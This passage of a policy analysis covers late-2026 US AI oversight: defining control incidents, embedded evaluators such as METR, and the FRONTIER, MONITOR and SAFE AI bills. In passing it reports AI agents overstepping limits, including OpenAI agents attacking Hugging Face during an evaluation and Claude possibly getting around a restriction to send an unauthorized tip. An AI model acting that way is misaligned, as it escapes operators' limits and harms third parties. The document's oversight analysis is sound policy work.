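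The document defines a *control incident* as one in which agents take significant actions that nobody told them to take and that compromise the limits their operator set. An incident does not count if an attacker tricked the agent into the action. A *near-miss* is an event that could foreseeably have become a control incident.

The Hugging Face attack clearly meets the definition. The Philadelphia tip probably does too if Claude got around a restriction to send it, because the examples include unauthorized communication with outsiders. Someone would still have to decide whether one false tip was "significant", and the agencies left a common scale of severity for future work. Finding a weakness in a cipher would not count if the model was doing what its operator had asked. A reporting system based only on this definition would miss the discovery that led the NSA to warn the most sensitive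 networks. The government also needs companies to report new abilities, which Biden's lapsed rule came closer to requiring.

The guidance at least brought the Center, the NSA and CISA together, five months after the argument over who should lead. NIST had started work on incident management before the summer's incidents, and more than 400 people attended its workshop in May. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), published in November, identified sharing information about incidents and clarifying who is responsible as areas for further work.

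### Evaluators inside the companies

While the government waited for reports, two developers let outside evaluators in. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners that regulators place in large banks. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

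| Evaluator | Access | Publication | Redaction and delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Center | Models before and after release, if the developer agrees | Officials paused at least some reports in June 2026 | The administration decides |
| NSA, under Executive Order 14409 | Covered models for up to 30 days, if the developer agrees | Classified benchmark | The government decides |
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with employee-like access | Anthropic has no veto | Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
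| Four assessors at OpenAI | A scope agreed with each | Each publishes independently | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |

Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

The main advantage of being inside a company is finding problems earlier. Both companies' agents misbehaved during internal work, before any pre-release review. Someone with an employee's access could read the records of such work, ask engineers what worried them, and check whether the company's monitoring caught the problem. With people at Halden, METR could have learned about the water-pump model while Halden's engineers were still using it privately.

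METR has shown that it will publish criticism. Five days after Anthropic's announcement, it released a review of Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. METR (October 2026), in *Review of the ‘Misalignment in high-stakes settings’ section in Anthropic’s Risk Report*, agreed with the claim as a best guess, mainly because the models' abilities were limited, but called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Redaction prevents readers from checking some of METR's evidence. Examples left out of the public version led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

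The comparison with bank examiners suggests that these evaluators could not replace government testers. Bank examiners work for a regulator that can order a bank to change its practices, whereas METR works at Anthropic because Anthropic invited it. A company can narrow such an agreement or let it lapse, and is most likely to do so when the findings become uncomfortable. Private evaluators also generally lack clearances for weapons tests, and they cannot warn the operators of secret networks. In the cryptography case, they might have noticed the discovery early, but the NSA would still have had to decide what to do about it.

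They would be more useful as a source for the government, but they would need the right to brief officials in confidence without the company's permission, and to include what the company had removed from the public version. If they had found Halden's model, a private warning to CISA would have been far better than a published report that attackers could also read. The Center would then need enough staff to understand the briefing and test the claim for itself.

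Embedded evaluators already publish findings about American companies' unreleased systems and internal practices, which the Center does not do. The White House cannot simply tell METR to stop. But there are few such evaluators, and METR is on both companies' lists. Its six people at Anthropic alone equal about a fifth of the Center's staff in August, and each evaluator who takes one of these posts leaves one fewer for the government to hire.

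## Autumn 2026: what Congress has proposed

The Commerce Department set up the Center on its own initiative, and no statute lists its main duties. Lutnick could therefore rename it and change its priorities with one announcement, and officials could pause its reports in June without asking Congress. By early December 2026, members of Congress had proposed one bill to give the Center a permanent legal basis and three larger bills to require outside checks on frontier models.

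### What a law could change

If a statute lists an office's duties, a commerce secretary who wants the office to stop testing for some danger has to persuade Congress or break the law. A statute can also create powers that an executive decision can't. Biden's reporting duty relied on a Cold War law about defense production, and the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict Anthropic's models in June. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) argues for a law written for frontier AI in place of existing powers that fit it badly. The June order is an example of this poor fit, because a rule about foreigners led Anthropic to switch off two models for Americans as well.

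A law cannot guarantee that agencies receive their funding. FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump’s science cuts ‘more difficult’* (2026) reports that the administration appears to be withholding science funds at several agencies, although Congress rejected most of the cuts the administration requested. Zoe Lofgren, who is due to lead the House Science Committee from January, wants future laws to be "more prescriptive on how money is spent".

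A law also protects only the activities it covers. If Congress required the Center to test models but didn't require it to publish the results, officials could repeat the June pause without breaking the law.

### Obernolte's bill

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, wrote the bill that would put the Center into law. The House Science Committee approved it unanimously on 25 June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would rename the body the Center for AI Security and Innovation, keeping the initials it had at the time.

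The bill authorizes $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032. Congress had provided up to $10 million for fiscal 2026. Obernolte himself called $20 million "insufficient" for the Center's responsibilities and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right figure. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also wanted more than $20 million and promised to work on the amount before the bill advanced.

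CNAS estimates that a Center with 100 staff would cost $59.2 million. The authorized amount is about a third of that. With $100 million and the same spending on computing and contracts, the Center could employ about 220 people.

Obernolte offered and withdrew another amendment, which would have removed a cap on how many "critical technical experts" the Center could hire. The cap matters as much as the budget, because extra money won't help the Center test more models if the law stops it from hiring the testers.

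Even the $20 million would only be a ceiling, because Congress usually authorizes a program in one law and provides the money, often a smaller amount, in another. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends $81.06 billion in regular discretionary spending and supports research on AI and other strategic fields at NIST and two other science agencies. The Center's full authorization would be about 0.025% of that total, small enough that Congress could find the money if it wanted to.

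### How the FRONTIER Act changed

Obernolte was also working with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, on rules for developers. Their 269-page draft of June 2026, the Great American AI Act, would have given the Center a legal basis, set rules for frontier models, and overridden many state AI laws. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Bullock thought it was the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but that it would do more harm than good unless Congress narrowed the part overriding state laws.

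Seven weeks later, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues from both parties introduced the core of the draft as a separate bill, according to the LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace*. The bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would license private "independent verification organizations" to assess the largest developers.

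The July bill sorts developers by size, measured over three years:

- A *large* frontier developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and hire an outside auditor every year to check that it has.
- A *very large* one has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion. A licensed verifier must also assess whether its precautions are good enough.

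A company has to pass both tests to fall into either group. A company that had raised $3 billion for research but had no products to sell would be in neither, even if it used a very dangerous model internally.

The bill defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those in later stages such as reinforcement learning. According to Kaplan, most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 were below that threshold. A developer's framework has to cover only its frontier models, so Anthropic's could leave out some of its leading models. The under secretary would review the threshold at least every two years and take into account better algorithms, which are a reason to lower it, but could only raise it.

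A verifier has to judge whether a model's "anticipated benefits" outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the size and probability of each. Suppose Halden expects its new model to bring its customers $2 billion of benefits, and the model adds a 5 percent chance of an attack on water systems that would cost $10 billion. The expected loss is $500 million, so the model passes on this arithmetic, even though the benefits would go to the customers and the harm would fall on the towns that lost their water. The bill gives the verifier no obvious reason to treat the two groups separately, although the under secretary could address this in the rules for assessments.

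In autumn Trahan released a revised version of the July bill. The Foundation for American Innovation explains that the July bill would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models. The revised version does not override stronger state laws. Obernolte has not formally joined it, though *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Trahan is still talking to him. Uniform rules had been part of the July bill's appeal. Scott Peters, a Democratic cosponsor, praised it in a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte for setting one clear standard instead of separate rules in fifty states.

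### Three bills compared

Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, published an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act on 19 November, and a discussion draft followed. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, released the MONITOR Act on 3 December, Targeted News Service reported. The table relies mainly on Hashim and colleagues, with details of FRONTIER from the July text.

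| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead agency | Commerce Department, through a new under secretary | Commerce Department, through a new regulator | Commerce Department, with powers for the Center |
| Who examines models | Licensed private verifiers | Independent verification organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Safety standards | Developers write their own frameworks; no binding federal standards | Developers need the government's approval | The government sets them |
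| Power to stop a model | The department can suspend development or deployment | No release without approval | The commerce secretary can block a release and order emergency halts |
| Stronger state laws | Remain | Remain | Remain |

Each bill would give the government a power that Executive Order 14409 explicitly withholds. The bills differ most in what happens if officials do nothing. FRONTIER would let a company release its model unless officials block it, whereas MONITOR would require their approval first. Under MONITOR, an administration that disliked a company could therefore hurt it just by delaying approval.

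The SAFE AI draft goes further than the others in regulating the speed of development. The Center could require a company to set limits on how fast its models' abilities grow, or on the computing and other inputs that go into them, and to keep "meaningful human oversight" of the work. Hashim and colleagues conclude that the Center could in effect ban fully automated AI research. The Center would need to measure the growth of abilities well enough to defend such a limit in court, and its published estimates of how far Chinese models lag show how much these measurements depend on the choice of tests.

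The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act is a smaller proposal that covers measurement but not limits. It would direct the Center to track trends in how well AI systems develop later AI models by themselves, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. The bill responds to a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the government to support the development of tools for pacing automated AI research. It resembles what Whittlestone and Clark proposed in 2021, except that the most important measurements now have to come from inside the companies.

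None of the three larger bills takes the decision away from politicians. Under the July FRONTIER text, the commerce secretary, who serves the president, would appoint the under secretary without a Senate vote. The power to appoint normally includes the power to dismiss. The outline of the SAFE AI Act promises "due process", according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). A right to challenge an order would help a company that officials treat unfairly, but it wouldn't help the public if officials ignored a bad test result, because the company would have no reason to complain.

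### Three months of internal use

Suppose one of these bills is fully in force, and a very large developer called Halden finishes a model above the training threshold on 1 September 2028. Its engineers use the model internally for three months before Halden releases it on 1 December. The model can write attacks on water pumps. Under the voluntary framework of 2026, Halden would not have to tell the government at any point.

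Under the **FRONTIER Act**, Halden has to explain in its published framework how it decides whether to use a model internally, so somebody at the company should have assessed the model before September. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) also describes reports on the risks of internal use and further reports at deployment. The government could learn about the pumps during the autumn if Halden reports promptly and candidly.

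The verifier might not be any faster. Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an earlier account of the Obernolte–Trahan plan, says verifiers would report at least twice a year. With reports due on 1 July and 1 January, the one covering this model would reach officials a month after its release, and they would mostly be reading about the model rather than testing it. Halden also wouldn't have to report an incident just because the model wrote an attack in a test. The incidents listed in the July text are theft of a model's weights, catastrophic harm, loss of control, and deception that defeats the developer's controls and materially raises the risk, and none of these has happened.

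Under **MONITOR**, Halden needs approval before 1 December. If the review takes 30 days, Halden has to apply by 1 November, and a verification organization can then test for the attacks before Halden releases the model. If the result is bad, the government can refuse the release. But officials wouldn't learn from a release rule alone what Halden's engineers were doing with the model in September and October.

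Under **SAFE AI**, government evaluators working at Halden test the model before Halden's engineers start using it, so officials know about the pumps by the end of August. The evaluators can run their own tasks and question the people who trained the model. The utilities get three months' warning instead of one, and the commerce secretary can delay the release if they need longer.

Even a rule that required tests before internal use would start too late to catch some attacks. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, which a company runs before it deploys a model anywhere. An on-site evaluator might notice such an attack early.

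In September, a coalition that included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies asked the Senate for government standards, mandatory independent evaluations before both internal and external use, and freedom for states to go further. The letter, from Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), predates the three new bills. SAFE AI is the bill that comes closest to what the coalition asked for.

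### Objections and answers

The sponsors of the July FRONTIER bill addressed concerns about cost by limiting its duties to companies with very large AI budgets. An annual audit is a minor expense for a developer that has spent $10 billion. The government's costs are a more serious concern. If SAFE AI placed ten evaluators in each of five companies, and each evaluator cost the $342,000 a year that CNAS assumed, staffing would cost $17.1 million a year, which is most of what Obernolte's bill authorizes for the whole Center.

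Requiring approval before release could delay American companies while Chinese ones go ahead, and Trump shortened the review in his executive order for that reason. Maloy replies that companies "ought to be able to show they've done their homework" before a powerful system goes into wide use. Her answer is convincing for a model like Halden's but less so for a minor update to an approved model. Under the July FRONTIER text, the under secretary would have to define which changes to a model are substantial, and any approval system would need a similar definition.

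The government can also be slow. Most of SAFE AI would take effect 18 months after it became law, although the emergency powers would start almost at once. If the length of software tasks that models can handle keeps doubling every six months, it will grow eightfold during those 18 months. FRONTIER allows 180 days for the main regulations and a year for the companies' frameworks. Under SAFE AI, evaluators could start sooner at companies that agreed to give them access, and Congress could add that to the draft.

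**Company secrets.** Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, a technology industry group, said the June draft's audits and data-sharing could put trade secrets at risk. His comment appeared in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, which also reports that each violation would have cost a developer $1 million. The July text requires the under secretary to set up a secure way to submit reports and a process for protecting trade secrets, and it allows companies to redact what they publish if they justify it. It also lets state attorneys general opt in to receive some of the reports, and each additional office that holds a copy gives hackers another target. SAFE AI may protect secrets better, even though its evaluators would see more, because an evaluator with a desk at Halden could leave the most sensitive material in the building.

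FRONTIER would make verifiers disclose their funding and prove their independence from the AI industry, to discourage leniency towards paying clients. A verifier could also lose its license if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had found the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer ignored. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman, who runs the group Fathom, argued that a competitive market of verifiers "accountable for real-world outcomes" would keep up with the technology better than fixed rules.

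The threat of losing a license is weaker than it looks. Catastrophes are rare, so a lenient verifier could collect fees for many years before one exposed its leniency. The exception also encourages a verifier to list every problem it can think of, which protects the verifier but makes the important warnings harder to find. The under secretary could reduce both problems by testing a sample of approved models directly.

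Developers can also influence the law. In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the draft much weaker than FRONTIER and argued that it might make stopping a dangerous release harder than it is now. Companies are entitled to lobby, and Anthropic knows more than most about what evaluators need, but a company's draft carries more weight than it should because Congress has few technical staff of its own.

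The objection that there are **too few testers** is the most serious, because it applies to every version. Khan argued that a testing requirement in OpenAI's blueprint would have real force only if the Center could keep up with every release. Khan added that, with roughly five frontier developers, the government might do the assessments faster and more independently than a private industry built from nothing.

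Supporters of private verifiers say that the government can't simply pay the Center to run the tests because the tests don't exist yet. That is true for some dangers, such as loss of control, but much less true for hacking, which the Center and UK AISI have tested for since 2024. The government would still need to hire experts if private verifiers ran the tests. Under the July FRONTIER text, the under secretary must find every element of a verifier's plan adequate before granting a license, which requires staff with enough expertise to write such a plan themselves.

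Demand for testers is already rising without a law. The Super Intelligence Force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, Hashim and colleagues report. In September, Schiff had called placing independent monitors inside the companies one of the most promising ideas he had heard, and wrote that only legislation could require it of all of them (Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*). If every developer looks for auditors in the same month, the few established evaluators can choose their clients, and some companies will probably hire people who have never tested a frontier model.

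### Where the bills stood in December

None of these proposals had become law by 4 December. Obernolte's bill on the Center had committee approval, but *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that none of the AI bills that committees approved over the summer had reached the House floor.

The July FRONTIER bill went to the Energy and Commerce Committee on the day its sponsors introduced it, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed it as pending there in September. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that cosponsor Suhas Subramanyam had pushed for a committee vote that month and, after the Hugging Face attack, wanted to add rules on containing models. MONITOR was a day old. When Beyer published the outline of SAFE AI, he was still asking experts and the relevant committees for advice on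 it.

When this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, bills that have not passed will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control the House, and Lofgren has named AI one of her priorities, though she expects it to be harder than quantum computing or fusion because it has become more partisan. SAFE AI is the only one of the three larger bills with a Republican sponsor. Supporters could try to attach parts of these bills to the annual defense bill, which is how the provision for the Pentagon's committee on future AI became law in 2025.
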